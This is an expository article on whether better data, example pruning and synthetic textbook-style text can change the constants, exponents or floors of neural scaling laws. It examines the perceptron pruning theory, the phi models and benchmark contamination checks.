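# Data quality and data pruning as ways to beat power-law scaling

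## Scaling exponents, constants and what better data could change

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula for how a machine-learning model's error falls as resources are added, such as training data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or computing power. The usual measure of error for a language model is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm, in nats, of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss tends to fall as a small power of the resource, so each further gain takes many times more of the resource than the one before. Better data is one proposed way to reduce that requirement. How much it can help depends on which part of the formula it changes, and researchers disagree about which part that is.

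### The formula and its history

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the standard network design for language, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only the amount of data D limited the model, the loss followed (D_c/D)^0.095, where D_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the data cut the loss by about 6%. Doubling the parameters, where the exponent was 0.076, cut it by about 5%. Under this formula, the loss approaches zero as D grows, which cannot be right for real text because some next words are unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must eventually flatten, but they did not see this in the range they tested. They also warned that the value of D_c depends on how text is split into tokens and has no fundamental meaning.

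Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula. From over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, they fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor: the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the shortfall of a network that has only N parameters, even if its training were perfect. B/D^β is the further shortfall from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The floor aside, what remains is the reducible loss. A and B are the constants, α and β the exponents. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

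In an appendix to the paper that introduced the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues remark that both exponents came out below one half, and that future models and training approaches should be designed to raise them.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the original constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after reconstructing 240 of the runs from a published graph and finding that the optimiser used in the original fit had stopped too early. Their refit has E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. It predicts a loss of about 1.97 nats for Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law. The floor, E, accounts for 1.82 nats of that loss, so only about 8% is reducible, though small differences in nats can mean large differences on practical tasks.

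### Why a small exponent is expensive

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. That is between six and seven times as much for β = 0.366, about twelve times for β = 0.28, and 1,024 times for β = 0.10. Each further halving multiplies the data by the same factor, so quartering the term at β = 0.10 takes about a million times as much data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which reducing error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data.

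The supply of text is also limited. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet, so a developer who already trains on a trillion tokens cannot find 1,024 times as much text there.

### Constant, exponent and floor as data multipliers

Better data could lower B, raise β or lower E. The three are easiest to compare through the data multiplier: how many times more ordinary data a developer would need to match the better data. Assume for now that both models have the same size and that the better data leaves A and α alone, so that the model-size term cancels. (This is a simplification. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that quality changes moved every term.)

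If better data cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale, it changes the scaling law's constant but not its exponent, β. With β = 0.10, achieving the same cut with the original data would take (1/0.9)^(1/0.10), or about 2.9, times as much data. This multiplier doesn't depend on the dataset size D, so it is the same at a billion tokens as at a quadrillion. At β = 0.366, the same 10% cut is worth only 1.3 times the data, so a fixed improvement looks more impressive when converted into data if the exponent is small.

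*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) proposes a law of this kind. It gives each dataset a quality score Q between 0 and 1 and treats D tokens of quality Q as equivalent to D·g(Q) clean tokens, where g rises with Q and equals 1 for clean data. In one worked case, a classification task where a fraction η of the labels is randomly wrong, the effective sample size is multiplied by (1−2η)². With 10% of labels wrong, 100 examples are equivalent to 64 clean ones, so each clean example is worth about 1.6 noisy ones at any dataset size. The law assumes that quality doesn't change the exponent, so it isn't by itself evidence for that claim.

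If better data changes the exponent, the multiplier grows with dataset size. Suppose β rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the two curves cross at 10^9 tokens. The multiplier is then (D/10^9)^0.2, which is about 4 at 10^12 tokens and 16 at 10^15. Below 10^9 tokens it is less than 1, so the data with the higher exponent performs worse there.

Training data closer to the test text can lower the fitted floor, E, even though the unpredictability of the test text does not depend on the training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that testing a model on a different kind of text from the one it trained on adds a roughly constant amount to the loss, and that constant becomes part of E in a fitted formula. If the floor drops by δ and the ordinary data's reducible loss is R, the multiplier is (1 − δ/R)^(−1/β). It grows as R shrinks, and once R has fallen to δ, no amount of ordinary data can match the better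 data.

The table compares the three, using β = 0.10 for the ordinary data and, in the last row, a reducible loss of 1 nat at 10^9 tokens.

| What the better data changes | Multiplier at 10^9 tokens | at 10^12 | at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: reducible loss 10% lower | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Exponent: 0.12 instead of 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Floor: 0.1 nat lower | 2.9 | 9.3 | 160 |

A developer can infer very little about the next scale up from a multiplier measured at a single scale. At 10^9 tokens, a change in the constant looks the same as a change in the floor, and a change in the exponent appears to have no effect.

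Calculating a multiplier from measured loss curves doesn't require a fitted scaling law. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes how to do this for training compute by interpolating along the baseline's curve to find the compute at which the baseline matches the loss of a model trained on filtered data, then dividing one compute figure by the other. The same procedure works with tokens instead of compute.

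### How a lower floor can look like a better exponent

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the exponent. When the formula also includes a floor, the slope of the total loss is β multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. That share shrinks as training grows, so a line fitted to the total loss underestimates β.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a β of 0.366. If the loss floor is not subtracted, the slope for a very large model, where the size term is negligible, is only about 0.135 at a billion tokens and 0.074 at ten billion. The 0.095 reported by Kaplan and colleagues falls between the two. Omitting the floor may therefore account for much of the gap between the early exponent and the later ones, though the data and the models also differed.

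Lowering the loss floor in that refit by half a nat, with everything else fixed, raises the slope at ten billion tokens from 0.074 to 0.094. Anyone who compared the two datasets by fitting straight lines on a log-log plot would report a 28% higher exponent, even though β is the same for both.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss against model size for six Pythia models, once with a loss floor and once without. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. Because of the floor, total loss should curve on a log-log plot instead of following a straight line.

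Including E in the fit is necessary, but it does not reliably determine the exponent when the range of scales is short. Between 5 and 100 billion tokens, the floor and data terms together never differ by more than about 0.02 nats between the original Hoffmann fit (E = 1.69, β = 0.285) and the refit (E = 1.82, β = 0.366), because the refit's higher floor offsets its steeper exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues could tell the two fits apart decisively with 240 runs, but a comparison with a dozen runs per dataset probably could not. The exponents in dispute are also close together. In the constructed example, curves with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12 differ by less than 5% of the reducible loss over a tenfold range of data.

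In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much extrapolations from similarly good fits can differ. On artificial data, they extrapolated to 300 times the range of the training runs. Two fits with errors within 1% of the lowest attainable gave predictions of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published sets of real runs, predictions from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, so better optimisation would reduce it.

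Estimates of the exponent and the floor also depend on the formula used. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that adding separate terms for N and D fits poorly when one is large and the other small, so they raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k. This reduced the errors but also lowered the estimated floor, from 1.75 to 1.14 nats on their own runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on another group's. They do not conclude that the floor has vanished. None of the runs was long enough for the loss to level off, so a constant floor cannot be separated from a slowly shrinking term. Exponents and floors from different formulas are not comparable, and showing that better data changed either one requires the same formula, the same test text and a wide range of scales.

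### Interventions and axes

Pruning ranks individual examples by a score, usually an estimate of their difficulty, and discards those that add the least. Filtering uses rules or a classifier to remove low-quality documents. Deduplication keeps one document from each group of copies or near-copies. Synthetic data is training text that another model wrote or rewrote, for example by turning web pages into textbook chapters.

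Pruning, filtering and deduplication all reduce a pool of all the collected data to a smaller kept set, and the fraction kept varies widely. Mohri and colleagues applied common filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Requiring a few ordinary English words such as "the" and "of" kept 50.4% of the tokens, a language filter kept 28.2%, and the full recipe behind the DCLM-Baseline dataset kept 2.1%.

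Whether a curve bends away from a power law can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows the size of the kept set, the size of the pool or the training compute. For example, a pruning method might keep a million more examples each time the pool grows tenfold, and each extra million might halve the error. The error would then fall exponentially with the size of the kept set, which is faster than any power law, but it would only halve with each tenfold increase in the pool, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. The kept set matters more to a developer whose main expense is training on each example, and the pool matters more to one who is running out of text to collect.

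The best amount of filtering also depends on compute, because a developer with compute to spare can train on the same text for several epochs, or full passes. Mohri and colleagues used a pool of about 670 million tokens, of which the DCLM-Baseline recipe keeps 14 million. A run of 10 billion tokens passes over the whole pool 15 times but over the filtered set about 700 times, and by then the model learns little from another pass. A filtered set can therefore be better per token than the full pool and still produce a worse model when compute is plentiful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a milder form of this effect, in which the best share of the pool to keep grew with compute C, as C^0.14 for one pool and C^0.25 for another. Ardalani and colleagues likewise found that the best treatment of the data depends on whether model size, data or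 compute is scarce.

### The rival positions

According to Sorscher and colleagues, pruning can make error fall faster than a power law in the number of examples kept, if a good score is used to rank the examples and pruning removes a larger share of them as the pool grows.

Textbook-style data changes the scaling law, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the paper on Microsoft's first phi model. The paper credits earlier work on synthetic stories with showing that data quality can "dramatically change the shape of the scaling laws".

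Subramanyam and colleagues propose a scaling law in which quality is a constant factor, so cleaner text counts as the same multiple of ordinary text at every scale.

The benefit of filtering fades with compute, according to Mohri and colleagues, until the best filter is no filter.

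## The case that pruning a dataset can beat the power law

Sorscher and colleagues attribute the power law to redundancy in the training data. A model learns less from each additional randomly chosen example because it already handles most of what the example contains. If researchers could identify the redundant examples beforehand, they could discard them, and the model would still learn something from every remaining example. Sorscher and colleagues worked out this idea for a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly, then looked for the same behaviour in image-recognition networks.

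### A solvable model of pruning

The classifier is a perceptron, which divides its inputs into two classes along a flat boundary. The inputs are random points in d dimensions, and a "teacher" perceptron gives each point its correct label. The pool consists of P labelled points. Pruning and training then go as follows:

1. Train a "probe" perceptron briefly on the pool.
2. Measure each example's margin, its distance from the probe's boundary. A large margin marks an easy example and a small margin a hard one.
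3. Keep the hardest fraction f of the pool and discard the rest.
4. Train a new perceptron, the "student", from scratch on the fP examples in the kept set.

The student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees. Sorscher and colleagues calculated this error in the limit where d and P are both very large, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Their formulas closely matched simulations with d = 200.

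Without pruning, the error is proportional to d/P, a power law with an exponent of 1 (the papers write it as -1), so ten times the data gives a tenth of the error. This is much steeper than the power laws in language modelling, but redundancy still slows the improvement. A new random point can correct the student only if it falls in the wedge between the student's boundary and the teacher's, and the wedge narrows as the student improves. Points close to the teacher's boundary are most likely to fall inside it, so these hard examples are worth keeping.

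Suppose the probe's boundary matches the teacher's, so the ranking is perfect. When P is small relative to d, keeping the hardest examples does worse than keeping a random subset, and keeping the easiest does better. Easy examples fix the rough direction of the boundary, and without them the student overfits. When P is large, the rough direction is already clear and the hard examples are more useful. Earlier experimenters had missed this reversal, probably because they started from large datasets. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed the reversal with a network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

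If the kept fraction f stays fixed while the pool grows, the error first drops exponentially with the size of the kept set, then returns to a power law with an exponent of 1. Always keeping the hardest 20% therefore changes only the constant. Beating the power law requires shrinking f as the pool grows. With the best f at each size, the error falls at least exponentially with the size of the kept set, because the information supplied by each kept example approaches one nat. A yes-or-no label can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so part of that information must come from the selection itself. Sorscher and colleagues likewise attribute their curve's faster-than-exponential fall to the choice of examples, which passes on some of the probe's information about the teacher.

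### Tests on image classifiers

The group trained ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet (about 1.2 million training images). On all three, keeping a fixed fraction of the data gave a power law with the same exponent as no pruning, but the lowest error over all pool sizes and fractions fell faster than that power law.

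On ImageNet, the fraction of data kept ranged from 10% to 100%, so the kept set varied only tenfold at any one pool size. Over that range, an exponential is hard to distinguish from a steeper power law. The SVHN curves also depend on an estimated error floor of 1.1%, which the group subtracted before plotting.

Real datasets have no teacher with a known boundary, so a pruning metric has to estimate difficulty in some other way. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten metrics on ImageNet. EL2N is the average size of the errors that one or more briefly trained networks make on an example. The forgetting score measures how often a network learns an example and later gets it wrong. Memorization measures how much including an example in the training set raises the probability that a network labels it correctly, which takes a great deal of computation.

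All of these need labels, but the group's own "self-supervised prototype" metric does not. It takes image representations from SWaV, a network trained on ImageNet without labels, groups them into clusters, and scores each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. For some of the metrics, the table gives the percentage of test images whose correct class was among the network's top five guesses. Training on all of ImageNet gave 90.8%.

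| Pruning metric | 80% of images kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Self-supervised prototypes | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Ensemble active learning | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Influence (maximum) | 89.8 | 88.1 |

Training on the 80% of ImageNet images chosen by the best metrics works nearly as well as training on the whole dataset. Three of the ten metrics did worse than random selection at that level, although many of the figures come from a single training run and differences of a few tenths may be noise. Needing 80 images instead of 100 is a data multiplier of 1.25, which is useful but gives little evidence about the exponent. Sorscher and colleagues point out that ImageNet may be a hard case for pruning, because its makers had already removed uninformative pictures.

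Pruning could remove much more data without hurting performance when the network was pretrained on other data. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a related dataset, did at least as well when fine-tuned on a pruned 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

Pruning reduced training compute in only some of the experiments. In the ImageNet scaling runs, every model trained for as many steps as it would have on the full dataset, so it passed over a smaller kept set more times. In separate runs with a fixed number of epochs, networks trained on 60% of the data used 60% of the compute and had similar learning curves.

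### How accurate the pruning metric must be

The exponential result assumes a perfect ranking. If the probe's boundary is at an angle to the teacher's, the examples it ranks as hardest cluster around the wrong boundary and give the student less information about the right one. The error then falls exponentially at first but later returns to a power law. At an angle of 10 degrees, pruning a large pool to below 24% of its original size stops helping, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

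These angles describe probes that are already good classifiers. A probe at 10 degrees misclassifies 10/180 of all inputs, or 5.6%, and one at 20 degrees misclassifies 11%. For small angles, the condition that Sorscher and colleagues derive implies that the smallest useful fraction is about 4.3 times the probe's error rate. Pruning usefully down to 1% would therefore take a probe with an error rate of about 0.23%, which might be accurate enough to use instead of the student.

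At an angle of zero the probe is the teacher, so a perfect metric already contains what the student is supposed to learn. An appendix to the same paper shows that, in the limit where the pruner can pick examples at exactly the best margin, the student recovers the teacher perfectly from a kept set of any size. The group sets this result aside as having no practical consequence because it requires an infinite pool, but it does show how much information about the teacher can reach the student through the selection of examples.

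An experiment on SVHN agrees with the theory. A power law bounded the error from below when the probe network was trained for only 4 epochs, but not when it was trained for 40.

The metrics available in practice may also fail in a way the perceptron model leaves out. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) study any method that scores each example separately and keeps those with the best scores. Such a method keeps one region of the data and ignores the rest, however large the pool becomes. For scores that depend on the labels, and for sufficiently flexible models, they prove that keeping less than some fraction of the data stops the error from ever approaching the best attainable level, which does not happen with a random subset.

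In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pruning with three published scores generally did worse than random selection when less than about 30% of the data was kept. It helped to choose part of the kept set at random and weight those examples to correct the imbalance. On a simple logistic regression task, this correction needed a half or a third as much data as random selection, but random selection still did better when only 10% of the pool was kept.

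This does not rule out the result for perceptrons. On synthetic data with a linear boundary, Ayed and Hayou found that a score-based method could beat the power law, given enough data. The method did poorly when it kept only a small fraction of the data and the boundary was nonlinear and the labels noisy. Their proofs also assume that the kept fraction stays fixed as the pool grows, and Ayed and Hayou say that their analysis does not cover a fraction that shrinks like 1/P. The theorems therefore do not rule out the strategy of shrinking f, but the experiments suggest that existing scores are too crude for it to work on real images.

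### The kept set and the pool

The perceptron model's error decays exponentially in the number of examples kept, whereas Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves a result in terms of the pool size P. The teacher is again linear and the inputs random, with a perfect pruning direction, but the student minimises squared loss instead of maximising the margin. Without pruning, its error is of order (d/P)^(1/2). The best possible pruning rule keeps only about 2d examples, in a thin band very close to the boundary, and reduces the error to about 0.230·d/P. This is of the same order as the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any learner could reach. Keeping the 2d hardest examples is almost as good, with an error of 0.266·d/P.

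The number 2d is a compromise, because fewer examples would be too few to determine the student's weights in all d dimensions, and more would require a wider band that includes less informative points.

Take d = 1,000. For pools of 10^6 and 10^7 examples, d/P is 10^-3 and 10^-4, and Dohmatob's formulas give these error rates:

| Pool | Error with the whole pool | Error with the best 2,000 examples |
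|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.76% | 0.023% |
| 10^7 | 0.24% | 0.0023% |

The kept set is the same size in both rows, yet the error falls tenfold. A graph of error against the size of the kept set would show a vertical drop, faster than any exponential. The same errors follow a power law with an exponent of 1 when plotted against the size of the pool.

Pruning raised the exponent for the pool from 1/2 to 1. Matching the pruned student by adding unpruned data would take about 1,100 times as much data at a pool of 10^6 and 11,000 times as much at 10^7. This multiplier grows with scale, as it must if the exponent has changed. But the exponent was only 1/2 because the student was trained with squared loss. The baseline learner that Sorscher and colleagues used, which maximizes the margin, already had an exponent of 1 without pruning. In this problem, a better training objective changes the exponent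 as much as pruning does, without discarding any data.

An error of order d/P is also the best that any learner can achieve from P random labelled examples. The kept set is part of the pool, so a student trained on it cannot beat that rate either, unless the pruning metric brings in knowledge from outside. Exponential decay in the kept set therefore needs an exponentially growing pool. Suppose the error starts near the limit and halves with every 1,000 examples added to the kept set. After 20,000 more examples, the error is about a million times lower and the pool must be about a million times larger, so the error still follows a power law in the size of the pool.

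Pruning also requires scoring all those examples, so the compute needed for scoring grows exponentially too. Sorscher and colleagues report exponential savings in compute for the perceptron, but they timed only the final fit. They suggest pruning a dataset once and training many models on the result, which would spread the scoring compute across those models without changing how it grows.

The size of the kept set is still the right measure when labels are the main expense. A hospital with millions of unlabelled scans could score them with a label-free metric and pay doctors to label only the ones it keeps. Pruning doesn't reduce labelling costs in language-model pretraining, because the next word in the text serves as the label.

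### When less data wins

Real labels are often wrong. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) add this to the model. A "generator" supplies the training labels, which may be wrong, and a separate pruner judges how hard each example is. They simulated small and large pools with accurate and inaccurate generators, and discarding data helped only when the pool was large and the generator was accurate. They also prove that when data is abundant, the fraction kept is fixed and the pruner is excellent, it is best to keep the hard examples if the generator is excellent and the easy ones if it is poor.

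A test on ImageNet, with labels supplied by a model, showed the same switch from easy to hard examples. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues use this theory to explain LIMO and s1, two 2025 projects that fine-tuned language models on small, heavily selected sets of worked mathematical problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 16.5%. Fine-tuning on 59,000 examples raised this to 53.3%, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples chosen from those 59,000 raised it to 56.7%. The two fine-tuned scores differ by only one of the competition's 30 questions, so it is safer to conclude that the other 58,000 examples added no measurable benefit than that removing them helped.

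More data did help on the hardest AIME questions. Another group's scores on them rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million, although the datasets came from different sources. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model is a strong generator for most of the competition, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it. They argue that it needs much more data for the hardest questions because it is a weak generator there.

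That is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to existing results and did not measure the generator's quality. The theory also matches these projects only loosely, because its generator writes the training labels, whereas in the projects, according to the paper, a large model such as DeepSeek's R1 wrote the solutions. A simpler explanation is that the base model had already learned most of the relevant mathematics in pretraining, so a thousand examples were enough to get the model to use it. This would resemble the CIFAR-10 result, where a pretrained network needed only a tenth of the fine-tuning data. Neither case shows how error scales for a model trained from scratch.

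### Morcos and DatologyAI

Ari Morcos, a co-author of the 2022 pruning paper, now runs DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The published summary of a talk by Morcos (2026), *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, credits that paper with showing suitable selection can change scaling behaviour, "including the exponent". It adds that the results are conditional and do not mean any filter will improve every model.

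Datology AI mostly advertises savings in training compute, not a better exponent. Its *Data quality is the compute multiplier* offers "10x fewer training FLOPs to match or beat leading models", where FLOPs are arithmetic operations. The notes to an interview with Morcos, Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need*, give a figure of 12 times faster training to reach baseline performance. A saving that stayed at ten or twelve times at every scale would change only the power law's constant. The company also promises that better data "raises the ceiling" on what a model can reach, which would correspond to a lower floor on the loss. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and none of them is a measurement of the exponent.

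## The case from small models trained on textbook-style data

Pruning can only choose among examples that someone has already collected. In 2023 a team at Microsoft Research went further and had large language models write new training text for small ones. The first result was phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python programs. *Textbooks Are All You Need* presents phi-1 as a case of high-quality data "breaking existing scaling laws", and credits earlier work on synthetic stories with showing that better data can change the shape of those laws.

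In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Each prompt included three words picked at random from a list of about 1,500, because otherwise the stories were very similar. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from this data to write several fluent, consistent paragraphs. Models trained on ordinary text rarely stay coherent for more than a few words, even with about 125 million parameters.

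The small models also had much less to learn, since the stories leave out most of the vocabulary and facts in ordinary text. In their one scaling-law experiment, Eldan and Li looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best size grew as a power of compute, as it does for ordinary text, and they suggested that the relation might be universal, though they had few data points. This is evidence that the law kept its usual form on very unusual data, but it concerns how to divide compute between model size and training steps, not how fast the loss falls as data grows. The phi-1 team may have meant only that coherent writing appeared at a much smaller model size, which is true of these stories but doesn't require a new exponent.

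### The data behind phi-1

The team started from 35 billion tokens of public Python code and programming questions. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for educational value to a beginner, and a simple classifier trained on those ratings picked out about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, with prompts that varied the topic and the intended reader. It also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions (180 million tokens), each asking for a function that matches a short description.

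The team pretrained phi-1 on the filtered code and the textbooks for about eight epochs, a little over 50 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned it on the exercises. Their main benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model must write a Python function from its description. The score is the percentage of problems where the model's first attempt passes the tests.

| Parameters | Training data | HumanEval |
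|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Unfiltered code | 12.19% |
| 350 million | Filtered code | 17.68% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% |
| 350 million | The same, then exercises | 45% |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks | 29% |
| 1.3 billion | The same, then exercises | 50.6% |

For the smaller model, filtering was worth nine more problems out of 164 and the textbooks another four. The exercises were worth about 40.

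The filtering result is the most relevant to scaling. The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.19% after about 200 billion tokens, while the model trained on filtered code did better in less than half as many steps. If training on unfiltered data never closes the gap, filtering seems to lower the error floor. But 200 billion tokens is nearly six passes over the unfiltered pool, so repetition may have caused some of the plateau. The two models' scores also differ by only nine problems.

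### From a high score to a new law

StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6% on HumanEval. phi-1 beat that score with about 1/230 of the training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. This single comparison doesn't show which part of the scaling law changed.

*Textbooks Are All You Need*, the phi-1 paper, fitted no scaling exponent, and its two model sizes would not have supported one. After training on the exercises, the larger model solved nine more of the 164 test problems than the smaller one. That difference is about one standard error, so the rate of improvement with model size could be anything from zero to quite steep.

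Better training also affects benchmark accuracy differently from loss. If a correct function depends on 20 independent choices, a model that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time solves 36% of such problems, and one that is right 97% of the time solves 54%. A small improvement per token can therefore appear as a large jump in the score.

The biggest jump came from fine-tuning phi-1 on exercises in the same format as the test, which may have lowered the error floor only for that test. "Textbooks Are All You Need" gives some evidence of a broader effect, though only through a few worked examples and not a measured score. After fine-tuning, phi-1 handled programming libraries such as Pygame and Tkinter much better, although the exercises didn't contain them. The paper suggests that the exercises helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining.

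*Textbooks Are All You Need* lists GPT-3.5, phi-1's teacher, at 175 billion parameters, about 135 times the size of phi-1, and gives no figure for its training tokens. The comparison with StarCoder leaves out the compute that OpenAI spent on training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This omission is reasonable for a developer who can already use such a model, because the teacher is already trained and many students can share it. It matters more for a claim about a law that relates resources to error, because the uncounted teacher already had much of the skill in question. GPT-3.5 scored 47% on HumanEval, and phi-1 solved about six more problems. The perfect pruning metric in the perceptron model had a similar weakness.

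"Textbooks Are All You Need" argues that a student model can plausibly outperform its teacher on a narrow task. It also reports many errors in the text from GPT-3.5 and predicts that GPT-4 would write better data. But a gain that depends on a better teacher is different from a gain from more data of the same kind.

### Did the exercises contain the test?

Some of the 880,000 exercises, which share the test's format, might be altered versions of HumanEval problems. The team searched for shared runs of 13 words and found four matches, all coincidental. They then removed exercises whose code was similar in meaning and structure to a HumanEval solution, and retrained the model. The strictest filter removed about 40% of the exercises. The table compares phi-1, the retrained model and StarCoder (with a helpful prompt added) on problems that did and did not have a close match among the original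 exercises.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | Retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching: 71 with a match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Strict matching: 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Loose matching: 116 with a match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Loose matching: 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

The retrained model still beat StarCoder overall, by 45.1% to 41.5% after the harshest removal, so copying cannot explain most of phi-1's score. The team concluded that contamination was not behind their result. But in the same figures, phi-1's whole advantage came from problems with a close match in the exercises. On the other problems, it scored within about two percentage points of StarCoder at every threshold.

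A separate group within the team, who had not seen the exercises, also wrote 50 deliberately odd new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. *Textbooks Are All You Need* calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems cannot support that claim. Phi-1's lead had been 17 points on HumanEval. It still matched a model twelve times its size on the new problems, which is impressive, so the saving in compute looks real. The size of its HumanEval lead, however, depended on how closely the exercises resembled the test.

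### Later phi models

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, extended the approach from code to common sense and general knowledge. They trained phi-1.5, which has the same architecture as phi-1, on phi-1's 7 billion tokens of data and about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text on 20,000 topics. It did about as well as models five times its size on common-sense benchmarks. They also trained versions of the same size on filtered web text and code alone, and on a mixture of web and synthetic text. These versions allow a cleaner comparison than the one with StarCoder.

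| Benchmark (% correct) | Web and code only | Mixture | Almost all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 47.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 30.9 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | under 3 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 17.2 | 41.4 | 34.1 |

Synthetic text greatly improved arithmetic but made no difference on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. HellaSwag is the benchmark closest to ordinary text prediction, so the gains seem to lie in the skills the synthetic text taught rather than in predicting language generally. The model trained on the mixture did better in arithmetic and Python than the one trained on synthetic text alone, but it was also trained on twice as many tokens, 300 billion against 150 billion. All three models have the same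 number of parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how the benefit changes with scale.

The arithmetic scores again raised the question of contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems from human writers. The new set, GSM1k, was matched to GSM8k in style and difficulty. Phi-2, the next model in the series, scored 56.6% on GSM8k and 50.4% on GSM1k. Phi-1.5 scored 5.1 points lower on the new problems, and four Phi-3 models scored between 1.1 and 4.4 points lower. Most of these gaps shrank under a different prompt, phi-2's to 3.4 points.

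The phi models were thus somewhat worse at arithmetic than their benchmark scores suggested, but most of the ability was real. Phi-2's 50.4% on the new problems is close to the 54.4% of Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked test questions fully explain such drops across all the models they tested. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles a benchmark, or released whichever version scored best on it. Textbook-style exercises could inflate scores by resembling a benchmark, even if they contain none of its questions.

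Microsoft had shifted its argument towards large training budgets by the time of phi-4 in 2024. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft argues in the phi-4 report that synthetic text especially helps reasoning at large budgets, where web text brings diminishing returns, but also acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. Testing whether the advantage grows with the budget requires training on each kind of data at many scales.

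### Loss curves for synthetic text

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. For the main comparison, they generated all the synthetic text with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. This text consisted of textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages, and web pages rephrased in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. They measured the models' loss on many kinds of English text, including novels, patents, court opinions and medical papers, but not on code or mathematics.

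Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text for many kinds of writing, especially at small data budgets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Mixtures did better. At larger data budgets, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training.

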